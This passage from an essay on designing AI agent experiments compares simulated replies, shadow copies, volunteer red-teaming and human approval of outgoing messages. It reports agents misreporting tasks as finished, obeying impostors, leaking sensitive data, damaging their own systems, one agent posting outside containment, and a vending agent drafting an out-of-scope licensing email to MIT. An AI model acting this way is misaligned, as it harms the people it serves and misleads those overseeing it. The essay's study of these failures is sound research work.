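An organiser can keep the real agent, with all its notes and tools, and simulate only the people it writes to. The mail system would intercept any message to a new address and have a language model answer, as Vending-Bench did for its wholesalers. The main drawback is a loss of realism, because language models tend to reply promptly and courteously, while real charities mostly don't answer. An agent that always gets an answer may begin to suspect that the replies aren't from real people.

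Replaying a real event avoids part of this problem. Sage has Heifer's actual replies and the notes the agents had at the time. It could give both to 50 fresh copies of Sonnet 4.5 and count how many turn the rejection into an endorsement. If each copy needed 15 minutes, the cost at the Village's rate would be

*50 × 0.25 hours × $8 = $100*

plus the time to set it up. For that, Sage would learn roughly how often the mistake happens, which the original campaign couldn't tell it, and no charity would get another email.

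Petersson has suggested something close to this for other people's businesses. He advises companies to build a "shadow copy", an AI that runs alongside the real company so that managers can see where the AI fails. Andon Labs could have tried this with a café. A human manager would have run the café while Mona read the same messages and listed what it would order, including the 3,000 gloves, without placing the orders.

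Both designs work best for single decisions. Once the agent departs from what really happened, the recorded replies no longer fit. If shadow Mona raises the price of a sandwich, real sales at the old price can't show whether anyone would have bought it at the new one. So a shadow café could reveal over-ordering, but not whether the business would make money.

### Volunteers, and the example of *Agents of Chaos*

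*Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment in early 2026 in which volunteers tried to break six agents with access similar to that of the agents in the AI Village. Each agent had lasting memory and its own isolated cloud computer, on which it was allowed to run any command. Most had an email account, and all could chat on private servers. They ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to such tools, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Each agent had an owner whose interests it was meant to serve.

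Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents, some as owners and some as people the agents had no reason to obey. They impersonated other people, invented emergencies, and tried to make the agents waste resources. When a test needed private information to steal, the team could plant details about a made-up person.

The study documents eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems, got stuck in wasteful loops, and passed unsafe practices to one another. They also resisted several attacks. The team didn't try to estimate how often agents fail, since proving that a weakness exists takes "only a single concrete counterexample".

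Many of these failures match ones from the shops and the Village, including false reports of finished tasks, obedience to impostors and the spread of bad information. The team found them in two weeks, with people who had chosen to take part. This is the best evidence that most of the table's findings could have been made without involving strangers.

The design had its own weaknesses. AI researchers who are trying to break an agent are even less typical users than Anthropic's snack buyers. Most of the agents' actions followed a human prompt, so the study provides less evidence about what agents do when left alone for months. The agents also weren't fully contained, since one posted about its experiences on Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents.

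Experiments on volunteers also take up more human time than experiments on strangers. If each of the 20 researchers spent an hour a day on the study for ten working days, that would total 200 hours, while 300 thank-you emails at a minute each would take five hours. The reason to prefer volunteers therefore has to be that they agreed to take part.

### A person behind every message

Willison proposes that a person approve every outgoing action that affects others. This would preserve more of the research than the organisers' arguments suggest, because an agent's draft shows what it was willing to send. In 2025 a customer who pretended to have $1 million asked one of Andon Labs' vending agents for new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licensing some, on behalf of what it called a business services company. A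 human reviewer stopped the email, but Andon Labs still learned how badly the agent had misjudged what a vending machine business does, and could publish the draft as an example.

The organiser loses the reply and everything that would have followed from it. A slow reviewer can also change the result by leaving an agent idle. An organiser could record both the drafts and the delays, so that readers can judge the agent separately from its supervision.

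Andon Labs is sceptical that human oversight will keep agents safe in the long run. Its Y Combinator profile includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Some evidence supports this view. In 2025 the company found that its staff couldn't read everything a few vending agents produced, so a business with thousands of agents couldn't have people check every step. Andon Labs set other models to watch its agents and flag problems. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a similar monitor, partly because they noticed the made-up phone number only afterwards.

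But an experiment doesn't run thousands of agents, as a business might, and only a small part of what an agent writes reaches outsiders. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, and someone at Andon Labs could have read all ten in a few minutes.
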